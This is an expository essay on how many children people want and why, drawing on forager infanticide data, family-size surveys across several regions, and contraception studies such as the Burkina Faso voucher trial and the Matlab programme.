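The surveys are therefore evidence against the idea that people want only sex. They also make Wright's version less plausible, since many people long for a child before they have one. The surveys cannot show whether evolution gave people a direct wish for children or a more general pleasure in nurturing that they turn into such a wish. The two would have similar effects for most couples, because a small family can satisfy either.

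### How foragers limited their families

Kaj Sotala argues that wanting sex was never enough for people to leave descendants, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he lists separate desires to have sex, to have children, and to care for children, including other people's. He uses infanticide among foragers as evidence that parents weighed children against other things long before modern contraception.

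Sotala takes his figures for the Ache and the Ayoreo from David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) gives the explorer Knud Rasmussen's 1931 count for the Netsilik Inuit. Hrdy and Hausfater, in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide* (1984), cite a much lower estimate for the !Kung of southern Africa.

| People | Reported infanticide | Circumstances | Source for the figure |
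|---|---|---|---|
| Ache, Paraguay | About a fifth of children | Short gaps between births, illness, deformity, no father, death of parents | Sotala, quoting Lancy |
| Ayoreo, Bolivia and Paraguay | 54 of 141 births (38%) | Scarce resources, no support from the father | Sotala, quoting Lancy |
| Netsilik Inuit, Arctic Canada | 38 girls out of 96 births (40%) | Dependence on men's hunting and fishing | Quillette |
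| !Kung, Kalahari | About 2% of births | Breastfeeding already kept births far apart | Hrdy and Hausfater |

The Ache figure overstates how often parents chose to have a smaller family. Some parents did make that choice. A man named Kuchingi told the anthropologists Kim Hill and Ana Magdalena Hurtado that his mother killed his newborn brother because she did not have enough milk for both boys. But the Ache also killed orphans, whose parents made no choice. In another case that Quillette quotes, a mother said nothing while others decided her baby's fate, and the band buried the baby, who had little hair and whom her new husband did not want.

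Lancy writes that the 141 Ayoreo births took place during the researchers' fieldwork. But Hrdy and Hausfater, who edited the volume containing the original study, describe its data as women's marital and reproductive histories, so the births probably spanned many years. The proportion is the same either way, but it depends on what a fairly small number of women were willing to tell outsiders, and the researchers reported that people were evasive.

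Infanticide was also far from universal. In a comparison of 72 societies, 36% reported killing infants born too soon after an older sibling. The practice was more common among hunters, gatherers and fishers than among herders and farmers. The !Kung had widely spaced births largely because breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, which happens whether or not parents want a small family. Sotala is right that some parents limited their families on purpose, but the evidence does not show that most ancestral parents did.

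Infanticide is also consistent with Wright's view, because he thinks love for a baby develops after its birth. The Gebusi of New Guinea did not name infants or regard them as fully human until they were about seven months old. Among the Yanomami of the Amazon, a woman named Bahimi killed her newborn son to save her milk for Ariwari, the child she was still nursing. She wept as she explained that she had no choice. Her decision fits a strong attachment to the child she already knew, but it would also fit a general wish for children if she could not raise both at once.

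Limiting births may even have left parents with more surviving children. Suppose a toddler and a newborn each have a 40% chance of surviving if their mother nurses both. On average, she will have 0.8 surviving children. If she gives up the newborn and the toddler's chance rises to 90%, the average is 0.9, and she may soon have another baby. Younger Ayoreo mothers, who had more childbearing years ahead of them, were more likely to commit infanticide than older ones, as this reasoning would predict.

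But a mother who cared only about her own quality of life might follow the same pattern, because she too could put off raising a child until conditions improved. Hrdy and Hausfater think the evidence cannot yet separate these explanations. They describe a Copper Inuit couple who considered both their descendants and their own comfort when they gave up a second infant daughter in a row. The couple thought the timing was bad, expected to have other children, and hoped for a son who would hunt for them in old age.

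### Whether people still make the old trade-off

Sotala concludes that people still want what their ancestors wanted and still weigh children against other desires. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78% had or wanted children, but some of them may have become parents without wanting to, so the figure is only rough support for a persistent desire for children.

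He also uses Lancy's work to explain why family sizes vary. Lancy argues that people have many children when relatives help raise them and the children will soon be useful workers. Foragers' children are dependent into their teens, so foragers prefer fewer, while farmers can put children to work early. Sotala adds the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to a forager's way of life. On this view, contraception lets people avoid farming societies' taboos on infanticide and makes family planning more like it was in the distant past.

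A commenter agreed that the old desires persist but said they now lead to fewer and fewer children. How much has changed depends on whether one counts births or surviving children. Populations grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so on average about two of a woman's children must have reached adulthood. Across the societies Quillette summarizes, 47% of children died before puberty. At that death rate, a woman needed about 3.8 births (2 ÷ 0.53) for two children to reach puberty. The world average is now 2.25 births per woman and most children survive, so the average woman has far fewer births than her distant ancestors but raises about as many children. In South Korea, where the average is 0.8 births, she raises less than half as many.

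This supports Sotala less than it seems to. Disease and food shortages killed many of the children foragers tried to raise, while many parents today could raise five or six children but stop at two. With today's food and medicine, the same desires could have produced much larger surviving families, but in most countries they have not. The commenter's point therefore holds even where the number of surviving children per family has hardly changed.

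The same commenter explained how old desires can lead to new behaviour. Some drives, such as the drive to breathe, almost fix what a person does. Others, such as curiosity and the fear of death, leave the method open, so people who had always hated disease could eradicate smallpox once they knew how. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood that aim and cheered the doctors on. Both are right about smallpox. The desire to care for a child is also open-ended. It might have led a forager to carry and feed several children, while it can lead a parent today to give one child twenty years of attention. The forager would recognize that parent's love but might be surprised that the family is so small.

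Sotala's further claim that people weigh their desires in the same way as before is harder to accept, because he describes the weighing as very complicated and dependent on culture, and almost any family size could result from such a process. Lancy's two conditions do lead to a testable prediction, that people who live far from their relatives and whose children do not work should have smaller families. But they do not predict whether such people will have two children or none.

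Contraception also changes when people have to decide. Another commenter objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because a woman must first go through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Sotala replied that he had not meant the two were equivalent. Bahimi had to give up a baby she had carried and could see, whereas a woman on the pill decides before there is any baby to love. If much of the desire to care for a child arises only when people meet one, as Wright thought, that desire will influence her decision less, even if she inherited the same feelings as Bahimi.

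The cues Rotkirch describes could add to the effect. People who see fewer babies among their friends and relatives have fewer occasions to start wanting one. Rotkirch knows of no research on how contact with babies has changed in cities, but if it has fallen along with births, low birth rates in one generation would weaken the desire for children in the next, even if people inherited the same traits and never thought about evolution.

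## Measuring how many children people want

If people who meet fewer babies come to want fewer children, surveys should show it. The results of American surveys depend on whether people are asked about the ideal family size or their own plans. The polling company Gallup puts the average ideal at 2.7 children, the same as in 2018, while the number that young adults plan to have has fallen below two.

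### Ideals, desires, intentions and wanted births

Suppose a divorced woman of 38 has one child. She thinks three is the best number for a family, would have liked two herself, and does not plan to have another. Depending on the question, a survey could record the number of children she wants as three, two or one.

A woman may consider three children ideal, want two, and intend to have one in total. Savelieva, Nitsche and colleagues (2021), in *Birth cohort changes in fertility ideals*, treat an ideal for families in general as a sign of social norms. A personal ideal is the number of children someone would have with perfect control over fertility and no obstacles. Researchers often treat this as the number the person wants. Intended family size is the number of children someone already has plus the number they plan to have.

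Demographers also use wanted fertility, which is the total fertility rate counting only births that mothers say they wanted. It can show births that women did not want, but it leaves out children they wanted and never had, so it cannot exceed the total fertility rate. In South Korea, wanted fertility could be no higher than 0.8 even if every woman wanted two children.

### Why American ideals and plans differ

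When Gallup first measured ideal family size in 1936, the average was 3.6. It stayed above three until the late 1960s, fell to 2.8 by 1973 and has since moved between 2.4 and 2.7, according to Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*. Gallup interviewed 1,002 people by phone for its latest poll, in July 2025, as Deseret News (2025) reports. Two children was the ideal for 40%, three for 27%, four for 11%, and five or more for 4%. Another 4% preferred one child and 2% none.

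Gallup asks about "the ideal number of children for a family to have", not about the respondent's own wishes. In *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, Starkey (2022) writes that she is so grateful for her sister that she might tell Gallup two children are ideal, yet neither sister wants any. She quotes the Gallup scientist Frank Newport, who agrees that the answers describe an ideal and not what people think would be best for themselves. In a 2025 article, Gallup nevertheless suggests that practical obstacles, more than changing attitudes, may be keeping births low. Supporting that conclusion would require asking people what they want for themselves.

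Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* comes closer, because it uses a government survey that asks people how many more children they intend to have, and adds the children they already have. For men and women aged 20 to 39, the average total fell from 2.3 in 2012 to 1.8 in 2023. Among women aged 20 to 24 it fell from 2.3 to 1.5, but among those aged 35 to 39 it did not fall significantly.

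Both results can be true, because someone can admire large families and still plan a small one, or none. Gallup also interviews adults of all ages, and most older respondents made their own decisions about children long ago. Its samples of young people are too small to show much about them. In 2023 adults under 30 were more likely than any other age group to favour three or more children, but in 2025 they were more likely than older adults to favour one or two.

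In Pew's figures, most of the fall in the number of children young women plan comes from more of them planning none. Between 2012 and 2023, the share of women aged 20 to 24 who had or planned at least one child fell from 93% to 66%. The average within that group stayed above two children, at about 2.47 in 2012 (2.3 ÷ 0.93) and 2.27 in 2023 (1.5 ÷ 0.66). If it had stayed at 2.47, the average for all women of that age would still have fallen from 2.3 to 1.6 (2.47 × 0.66). The growing share of women who plan no children therefore accounts for about 0.7 of the total fall of 0.8.

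Some of the fall may come from a change in the survey's method. *Young Adults Want Fewer Children* (Downey, 2025) notes that interviewers used to meet everyone face to face, whereas about 75% of people in the latest round answered online. Online respondents were less likely to want children, but they also reported having fewer children already, and answering online is unlikely to make people misreport how many they have. Downey therefore suspects that the two groups differed from the start, and he accepts the trend for now. Savelieva and colleagues cite a study by Hartnett and Gemmill that found intended family size falling in the United States between 2006 and 2017, before the latest round, so the new method is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

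The same survey has separate questions on whether people want a child and whether they intend to have one. About 76% of women born in the 2000s want one, compared with 87% of earlier generations at the same ages, and 69% intend to have one, compared with 80–82%. Desires and plans have fallen by similar amounts. Among women in their thirties, the share who want a child sometimes exceeds the share who intend to have one by more than 20 percentage points. Downey infers that young people are having fewer children because they want fewer, not because something prevents them. Young women are indeed less likely to say they want a child, though poor prospects could be weakening that desire.

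### How strong the wish is

A woman who tells a pollster that she wants two children may want them badly or hardly at all. In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, Behrman, Marshall and Keusch tested how strongly women prefer two children in an online experiment with 1,785 American women aged 18 to 35. Each woman chose between imaginary families that differed in the number of children, income, working hours, the parents' relationship and other features. The women did not significantly prefer two children over none, one or three, but they clearly preferred two children over four. Being married and being able to pay the household bills mattered more to them than having two children.

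Strong individual preferences can cancel out in an average of this kind. If half the women badly wanted two children and half badly wanted none, neither number would score higher on average. The experiment shows that young American women do not share a strong preference for exactly two, but individual women may still have strong preferences.

Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed 7,975 American adults in the summer of 2026, focusing on people aged 25 to 34 who had never married and had no children. Most of this group wanted to marry, and a smaller share were interested in having children. When they judged descriptions of possible lives, a good relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home each added much more to expected satisfaction than children did. Children reduced expected satisfaction if there was no good relationship.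 Among parents who were or had been married, children raised it. Kearney and colleagues point out that this difference could have existed before the parents had children or developed afterwards. People who most want a family are also likely to start one early, so the childless group probably contains a smaller share of them than the whole population does.

### Europe, East Asia and Africa

Europeans have for decades most often named two as the ideal number of children. *Two Is Best?* (Sobotka and Beaujouan, 2014) combined 168 surveys of women of childbearing age in 37 countries, carried out between 1979 and 2012. Six in ten women considered two children ideal. Most national averages were close to 2.2, and very few were below 1.9.

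Newer surveys give lower figures, at least for the young. INED, France's institute for demographic research, reports that the number of children desired by women under 30 fell from 2.5 to 1.9 in twenty years. Over roughly the same period, the share of French adults who considered two children ideal rose from 47% in 1998 to 65% in 2024, mainly because fewer people preferred three or more. A researcher told the German broadcaster DW that women and men in Germany wanted about 1.8 children on average in 2024, when the birth rate was 1.35. B.T.'s *Unge drømmer om en børneflok men noget spænder ben* (2026) describes a Danish study of about 30,000 young people, in which eight in ten wanted children, preferably two or three.

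Savelieva and colleagues used surveys from 2007 to 2018 to compare how many children Finns born in different years considered ideal for themselves. Women born in the 1970s had an average ideal of 2.2 to 2.3 children at age 30, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 for those born in the 1980s. As in the American figures, most of the difference came from people who wanted no children. An average can fall from 2 to 1.7 because everyone wants slightly fewer children, or because 15 people in every 100 switch from wanting two to wanting none while the rest want as many as before.

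Surveys in East Asia show that people can consider two children ideal even where fertility is very low. In a 2025 survey by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), two was the most common ideal among both South Korean men (42%) and women (40%), according to Population Connection's *The "real fertility crisis"?*. In Shanghai, *Fertility Intention and Related Factors for Having a Second or Third Child* covers 1,026 couples with one or two children. Among couples with one child, 58% called two ideal, but only 16% intended to have a second. If the survey had asked only about ideals, most of these couples would have seemed to want another baby.

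The largest ideal family sizes are in Africa. New Security Beat summarizes Charles Westoff's review of Demographic and Health Surveys, which are large household surveys in poorer countries. The review covers 60 countries between 2000 and 2008. In some countries of western and central Africa, people wanted six children on average, and men wanted slightly more than women. The desired number was falling in most other parts of the developing world, and Westoff concluded that this had lowered fertility more than any reduction in unwanted births had.

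More recent surveys report smaller ideal family sizes in Africa. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) reports a survey of 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. The most common ideal was two children in five of seven world regions, and three or four in the other two, which cover most of sub-Saharan Africa. But UNFPA recruited respondents through online panel companies. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Diene Keita*, UNFPA's Alessio Cangiano warned that in countries where few people are online, those who are tend to have a higher social status. The 2026 figures therefore cannot show how far African ideals have fallen since Westoff's review.

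Even so, people in high-fertility countries do not always want very large families. In UNFPA's 2025 survey, 34% of Nigerian women wanted two children and only 21% wanted four or more, although the country's fertility rate is 4.3. Among Nigerian men, 20% wanted two and 32% wanted four or more. DeRose, in *The Ideal and the Reality of European Family Size*, finds that Africans tend to have somewhat more children than they consider ideal, while Europeans fall short of their ideals by a larger margin.

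### Counting people who want none

Counting childfree people takes at least two questions, one about having children and one about wanting them. If a survey includes only the first question, the count will include people who are still waiting, are infertile or never found a partner. It is easy to confuse "childfree" with "without children", as Cangiano did when he reported that 72% of "childfree" women aged 35 to 39, and nearly 80% of such men, would ideally like children. By the usual definition, which excludes people who want children, at most 28% of those women and just over 20% of the men were childfree.

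The estimates below differ in whom they cover and in what they count.

| What the survey counts | Group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no children and reports no wish for any | All US adults, 2023 | 8% | Gallup's *Americans' Preference for Larger Families Highest Since 1971* |
| The same people, as a share of adults without children | US adults without children, 2023 | 26% (8 ÷ 31) | Calculated from the same poll |
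| Has no children and plans none | US women aged 20–39, 2023 | 23% | Pew Research Center |
| Does not say she wants a baby | US women born in the 2000s, 2022–23 | 24% | Downey |
| Does not say she intends to have a baby | The same women | 31% | Downey |
| Gives zero as a personal ideal | Finns aged 20–45, 2007–2018 | 15% | Savelieva and colleagues |

Changing "want" to "intend" in the question raises the share counted as childfree by seven percentage points among the same American women. A woman who longs for a baby but has given up hope of having one will say that she does not intend to, so she should not be counted as childfree. Downey's figures also include a few young mothers who want no more children.

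Respondents' ages also affect the results. Most of the adults in Gallup's poll were already parents, which keeps its figure low, while a survey of women in their early twenties includes many who may change their minds. But age cannot explain every difference. Sotala's figure of 22% comes from a study by Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal that also covered adults of all ages, yet its estimate is nearly three times Gallup's. The study covered only Michigan, which may differ from the country as a whole, and its questions were worded differently from Gallup's. It seems safe to say only that childfree people are a minority in all these surveys, and that in the United States and Finland the young are more likely than earlier generations to want no children.

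Only 9% of respondents to UNFPA's 2026 survey did not want at least one child, according to Xinhua's *Young people face growing barriers to financial independence, family life* (2026). The sample included many people from countries where almost everyone expects to become a parent, so the figure is a poor guide to Finland or Michigan.

### How the answers can mislead

Parents tend to prefer the number of children they have. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 54% of parents with two children thought two was ideal, and 46% of those with three thought three was. In Shanghai, the average ideal was 1.61 among couples with one child and 2.06 among couples with two. Some of these parents may have had as many children as they wanted, while others may have changed their ideal to fit their family. To separate these explanations, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. Savelieva and colleagues cite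 two studies in which people's ideals rose after the birth of a child. *Male–Female Fertility Differentials Across 17 High-Income Countries* also cites evidence that people adapt their ideals to the number of children they were able to have.

The adjustment is far from complete. Among American parents of four or more, 49% told Gallup that between one and three children was ideal, while 43% preferred at least four. This bias probably affects wanted fertility more, since few mothers would like to tell an interviewer that they had not wanted a child they now love.

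Social norms can bias answers towards two children. A respondent who has never thought about the ideal family may name the kind she sees around her, and someone who wants no children may hesitate to tell an interviewer. If people base their answers on the families around them, ideals partly follow birth rates. Savelieva and colleagues discuss the low-fertility trap hypothesis, in which young people who grow up among small families come to see them as ideal and then have fewer children themselves.

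Plans have a different weakness, because people usually plan more children than they have. Pew found that in 2002, American women aged 20 to 24 had or planned an average of 2.4 children. By 2023, when women of that generation were in their early forties, they had an average of 1.9. The two samples included different women, but both were meant to represent the same generation.

Some people do not give a number. *Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size* uses a question about how many children people would like, or would have liked, "for you personally". In some countries as many as 13% of men and 7% of women answered "don't know" or refused, and the analysis excludes them. Counting every "don't know" as zero gave similar results. In Gallup's 2025 poll, the published answers add up to 88%, so about one person in eight gave no number.

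This matters for the argument from contraception because someone who wanted as many children as possible might well not give a number. An answer like "as many as God sends" would be left out of the average, although it is closer than "three" to what a person trying to maximize her fitness might say. But even if everyone in Gallup's poll who gave no number had meant something like this, they would have been a small minority.

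### Some children or as many as possible

A woman who had her first baby at 20 and another every two and a half years until she was 40 would have nine children. Hardly anyone in rich countries considers even half that many ideal. Only 4% of Americans give five or more as their ideal, and in Shanghai only one of the 1,026 couples chose four or more. It is hard to explain these answers by people's circumstances, because people can set aside what they can afford when they describe an ideal. Some respondents no doubt still think about the cost, but if they wanted as many children as possible and only lacked the money, their ideals would probably be much higher than two or three.

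The African figures are harder to interpret. Where relatives help with childcare and children soon start working, six may be close to the number a family can raise, so an ideal of six could reflect a wish for as many children as possible or for a large but limited family. Changes in living conditions should help distinguish the two. Better food and medicine let parents raise more children, so people who wanted as many as possible should raise their ideals. Westoff instead found that desired numbers fell in most of the developing world while child deaths were also falling.

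A person could still want as many descendants as possible and believe that having two well-supported children is the best way to get them. Surveys of ideal family size cannot rule this out because they do not include questions about what people hope their children will achieve. When UNFPA asked about reasons for having children, people gave the highest rating to the joy and happiness that children bring, which eight in ten considered important. Two children can bring a lot of joy, and a third need not add as much.

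The Shanghai couples who already had two children gave answers consistent with this. Only 9% intended to have a third, and their average ideal was 2.06 children, almost exactly the number they had. Many of the one-child couples, by contrast, had stopped short of the number they called ideal.

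## Separating choice from circumstance

Some of the one-child couples in Shanghai may have decided against a second child, while others may have lacked the money, the room or the time for one. Only the couples who could have had a second child and chose not to are good evidence of what people do when reproduction is up to them.

It also matters whether contraception caused small families or only helped people who already wanted them. If people wanted sex but not children, births should have fallen sharply wherever they could get reliable contraception.

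### Small families before the pill

Birth rates in much of Europe had been falling for generations when American women could first get the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. The French decline began in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most others, and couples relied mainly on withdrawal. Annual births there fell from about 33 per 1,000 people around 1800 to about 21 in 1900.

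An unreliable method can greatly reduce family size. In the earlier example, withdrawal cut a couple's monthly chance of conceiving from 20% to 4%, which lengthened their average wait for a pregnancy from 5 months (1 ÷ 0.2) to 25 months (1 ÷ 0.04).

*Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett, 1994) compares Europe around 1800 with poor countries in 1990. Europe had about 31 births per 1,000 people, while the poor countries had 38, even though modern contraceptives existed by then. The comparison is rough because the populations had different shares of young adults. Europeans also married late, which reduces births whether or not couples want small families. The fall in French births during the nineteenth century is therefore better evidence of deliberate control than Europe's low birth rates around 1800.

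Britain's birth rate halved in about fifty years from the 1870s. Rubber condoms were already on sale, so contraceptives may have contributed, but nobody had a method as reliable as the pill. Couples did not need modern contraception to have smaller families. Demographers have argued for thirty years about whether it made a difference in countries where births remained high.

### Wanted and unwanted births

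Pritchett thought that fertility differed between developing countries mainly because women wanted different numbers of children. He used 66 national surveys to calculate desired fertility, which leaves out births beyond the number a mother said she wanted. The line that best fitted his data was:

total fertility rate = 1.36 + 0.89 × desired fertility

If desired fertility is 3 in one country and 6 in another, the formula predicts fertility rates of about 4.0 and 6.7. Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility.

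Pritchett tried to correct for mothers' reluctance to call a child unwanted by using women's answers about whether they wanted another child, and the relationship hardly changed. But he also calculated desired fertility from actual births, so the two figures tend to rise together. Casterline (2009), in *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*, repeated the analysis on 238 surveys with a measure less prone to both problems, and wanted fertility still accounted for 83% of the variation.

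But differences between countries at one time do not show why fertility falls within a country. That takes at least two surveys of the same country. The total fertility rate is the sum of wanted and unwanted fertility, so a decline can be divided between the two. In Mexico, the total fell by 1.7 births per woman between 1976 and 1987. Wanted fertility fell by 1.6 and unwanted fertility by 0.1, so the fall in wanted fertility accounts for 94% of the decline.

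Mexico is close to Pritchett's ideal case. Casterline found a very different pattern in Pakistan before 1991, and *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility* (Bongaarts, 2021) found large differences between regions.

| Where and when | Share of the fall from wanted births | Share from unwanted births | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1976–1987 | 94% | 6% | Calculated from Pritchett |
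| Pakistan, 1975–1991 | 20% | 80% | Casterline |
| Pakistan, 1991–2006 | 94% | 6% | Casterline |
| 44 countries, median | 74% | 26% | Casterline |
| 54 countries, average | 60% | 40% | Bongaarts |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, within the 54 | 86% | 14% | Bongaarts |
| Asia, Latin America and North Africa, within the 54 | 35% | 65% | Bongaarts |

Casterline thinks that even this method understates the effect of better birth control. Suppose that 20 women in every 100 want no more children, and a quarter of them have a baby in a given year. That makes 5 unwanted births. Twenty years later, 50 in every 100 want no more children, but only a tenth of them have a baby. That again makes 5 unwanted births, even though women who want to stop have become much better at avoiding pregnancy. After allowing for this, Casterline concluded that better birth control had contributed at least as much to falling fertility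 as lower wanted fertility had.

The effects of wanting fewer children and having access to birth control are hard to separate because people who want fewer children have more reason to learn how to avoid having them. Without birth control, a woman who has all the children she wants by 25 could have another half a dozen before menopause. In *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, Bongaarts (2024) faults both sides and rejects any claim that either wishes or birth control explains nearly everything. That seems the best reading of the evidence. The dispute matters less for judging what people want than for deciding whether governments should pay for clinics. A couple who stop at three children because they want three have made a choice, whether their parents wanted six or wanted three and could not stop.

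### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Experiments can show what happens when contraception becomes easier to get while people's wishes stay the same. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports one in rural Burkina Faso, with 14,545 households in 499 villages. The researchers randomly chose 50 of 100 health centres. Married women aged 17 to 35 living near those centres received vouchers for free contraception, and those near the other 50 received a 10% discount.

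Over the next three years, 62% of the women with the discount had a baby. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower among women with free contraception. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.7, so the true effect could be zero and is unlikely to be large. Contraceptive use did not rise, because the vouchers mostly paid for contraception that women would have used anyway.

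Free contraception had no statistically significant effect on births, even among the 41% of women who had said they could not afford contraception. This is surprising because cost looked like a serious obstacle. A contraceptive implant cost about $5 to insert, and half the rural population lived on $250 a year or less.

A simpler explanation is that most of the women, 92%, wanted another child. On average they had been pregnant 3.5 times and wanted six children, while their husbands wanted nine. Dupas and colleagues quote a common saying, "The rich have money, the poor have children." They think wanting many children may make economic sense, since children provide security for parents who have few savings and no pension.

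The researchers also tested whether mistaken beliefs kept the desired number of children high. They told some families that child deaths had fallen, and organized debates or film screenings about family size in some villages. None of this reduced births, with or without free contraception. But the families who heard about child deaths did not change their estimates of the risk, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done had they believed the news.

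The trial also covered only three years, a short time for women who want six children. Most of the women were still building their families, so the trial mainly tested whether they would space births further apart. Free contraception might matter more to women who already have all the children they want. Dupas and colleagues estimate that thirty years of free contraception would reduce a woman's lifetime births by at most about 0.34, but this assumes that the effect would be the same at every age.

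### The programme in Matlab

A programme in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, had a much larger effect. An earlier project there, which began in 1975, delivered free pills and condoms door to door. Pritchett reports that in the project's second year, fertility was 1.8% higher in the villages it served than in the comparison villages.

In October 1977 a research centre tried a more intensive approach. It employed educated married women from the villages to make fortnightly visits to every married woman who could conceive. They offered several methods, including injections, and helped with side effects. Within 18 months contraceptive use rose from 7% to 33%. By 1980 the fertility rate was 5.1 in the programme area and 6.7 in the comparison area.

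The programme covered about half of an area with 149 villages and 200,000 people. Its organizers chose neighbouring blocks of villages instead of assigning villages at random. Lam (2021), in *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women’s health*, describes the blocks as very similar before the programme began. Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021), in *Thirty-five years later*, followed 1,820 women from the areas with and without the programme until 2012, when even the youngest were about 40. The estimated effects allow for other differences between the women, so they do not exactly match the differences between the two groups' averages.

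| Women's years of birth | Average births, programme area | Average births, comparison area | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 6.66 | 7.20 | 0.52 fewer |
| 1950–1961 | 4.95 | 5.72 | 0.67 fewer |
| 1962–1973 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 0.50 fewer |

The programme clearly reduced completed fertility. But fertility also fell in the comparison area, from an average of 7.20 births among the oldest women to 4.30 among the youngest. That decline of 2.9 births is more than four times the programme's largest effect. Contraception may also account for part of it, because women in the comparison area could use the ordinary government services, and from 1989 they received the same services as women in the programme area.

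Several things could explain why Matlab succeeded where Burkina Faso did not. Many women in Matlab could not travel freely, and 42% of those in the programme area felt that their husbands or others disapproved of contraception. Regular visits from a respected neighbour helped with both problems, neither of which a voucher addresses. The programme also included health care for mothers and children, which *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* treats as an important part of its success. Parents who expect their children to survive may want fewer births, and visits from a woman who uses contraception may change what her neighbours want.

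Pritchett estimates that the programme's core services also cost 35 times as much per married woman as Asian governments typically spent on family planning. Ordinary programmes have had smaller effects. Miller and Babiarz (2014) report in *Family Planning* that these programmes account for 4–20% of the decline in fertility in studies that find any significant effect.

Free contraception in Burkina Faso did not cause a steep fall in births, which counts against the idea that people want only sex and have children by accident. It is harder to say why people there wanted children. A woman may want a son to support her in old age without having an inherited longing for a baby, although she may well have both.

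In countries where people want small families, they depend more on birth control to have the number of children they want. An analysis in N-IUSSP, an online magazine of population research, found that in countries where the average desired family is close to two children, women have about 2.3 unplanned pregnancies over their lives, of which 1.1 end in abortion. Without contraception and abortion, many of these women would have more children than they want.

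### How many people miss the number they want

People can also end up with fewer children than they want. In a press release from UNFPA (2025), Natalia Kanem, then its executive director, said the issue was "lack of choice, not desire". Her evidence included a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries that together have 37% of the world's population.

Lack of choice can raise fertility as well as lower it. About one in five respondents expected not to have the number of children they wanted. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) explains that most of these people expected to have too few, but some expected to have too many. In Nigeria, more than one person in ten expected to have more children than they wanted. A third of all respondents said that they or their partner had had an unintended pregnancy. Population Connection, a campaign group, thinks the media neglected this problem.

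Money was the most common obstacle. UN News (2025) reports that 39% cited economic barriers, while UNFPA reports that more than half of respondents expected financial worries, including housing, childcare and insecure work, to lead them to have fewer children. The higher figure probably counts more kinds of worry. Both figures are well above the one in five who expected to miss the number of children they wanted, which means that many people who named a financial obstacle did not expect to miss theirs. Some may have already lowered that number to one they thought they could manage.

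If one woman in five has one child fewer than she wants, and nobody has too many, removing every obstacle would raise average family size by 0.2 children. In South Korea, that would raise the fertility rate from 0.8 to 1.0. The shortfall may be larger than young people expect, because 40% of respondents over 50 in UNFPA's survey said they had not had the number of children they wanted. If all of them had one child too few, the average shortfall would be 0.4 children.

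Studies that compare plans with completed families also find a shortfall. In 2019 the demographers Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer compared the family plans that women born in the early 1970s reported in their early twenties with the families women of that generation went on to have. In all 19 European countries they examined, and in the United States, women had fewer children on average than they had intended, and more remained childless than had planned to. In *Unrealized fertility*, Casterline and Han find that it is also common for people to have fewer children than they want in most of the non-Western societies they studied.

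People who have fewer children than they once planned may have changed their minds. A woman who at 22 intended to have three children may enjoy her work, find one child exhausting, and decide at 35 that one is enough. Another woman with the same plan may have one child and spend those years trying to conceive another. Both have two fewer children than they planned, but only the second has fewer than she now wants.

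### Why some Americans have no children

For the Pew Research Center report *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children*, Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão (2024) asked people directly about their reasons. They surveyed 2,542 people aged 50 and over who had never had children, of whom 38% had wanted children at some time, 32% had never wanted them, and 25% had not been sure. They also surveyed 770 people under 50 who had no children and thought they were unlikely to have any. Respondents could give more than one major reason.

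| Major reason | Aged 50 and over | Under 50 and unlikely to have children |
|---|---|---|
| It just never happened | 39% | Not asked |
| Did not find the right partner | 33% | 24% |
| Just don't want to, or didn't | 31% | 57% |
| Wanted to focus on other things | 21% | 44% |
| Infertility or other medical reasons | 15% | 13% |
| Concerns about the state of the world | 13% | 38% |
| Could not afford to raise a child | 12% | 36% |
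| A partner who did not want children | 10% | 11% |

The researchers chose the two groups in the third row differently, so the figures don't show that the share of childless people who don't want children has almost doubled in a generation. The older group includes everyone who remained childless, even people who spent years hoping for a child. The younger group excludes people who still think they are likely to become parents.

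In a 2023 Pew survey, 47% of childless adults under 50 said they were unlikely to have children. If 57% of that group simply didn't want any, that would be 27% of all childless adults under 50 (0.57 × 0.47), slightly below the older group's 31%. This comparison isn't fair either, because many of the younger adults will become parents, but it shows how much the result depends on whom the researchers include. The share who think they are unlikely to have children rose from 37% in 2018 to 47% in 2023, which is better evidence of a change.

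People's reasons for not having children depended strongly on whether they had ever wanted a child. Among the older people who had, 51% said it just never happened, 41% had not found the right partner, and 25% mentioned infertility. Among those who had never wanted children, 77% gave not wanting them as a major reason and only 5% mentioned infertility. These answers suggest that childless people include two large groups with different histories.

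"It just never happened" is harder to classify than infertility. It could describe a man who never met anyone he wanted to marry, or a couple who kept postponing a decision until it was too late. The couple may have wanted a child, but each year wanted something else more. A fifth of the people who had never wanted children also gave this reason, so it does not always describe a disappointment.

### What people mean by "too expensive"

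The same difficulty arises with money, because people who tell a pollster that a child is too expensive may be unable to pay for one or may prefer to use the money for other things. Suppose a child would cost $10,000 a year. A couple who earn $40,000 a year after tax and spend $38,000 on rent, food and other necessities could not pay for one without help. A couple who earn $100,000 and spend $60,000 on necessities could, but they would have to give up a quarter of what they now put towards a larger flat, holidays and savings. If they say a child is too expensive, they are ranking a child below those other things.

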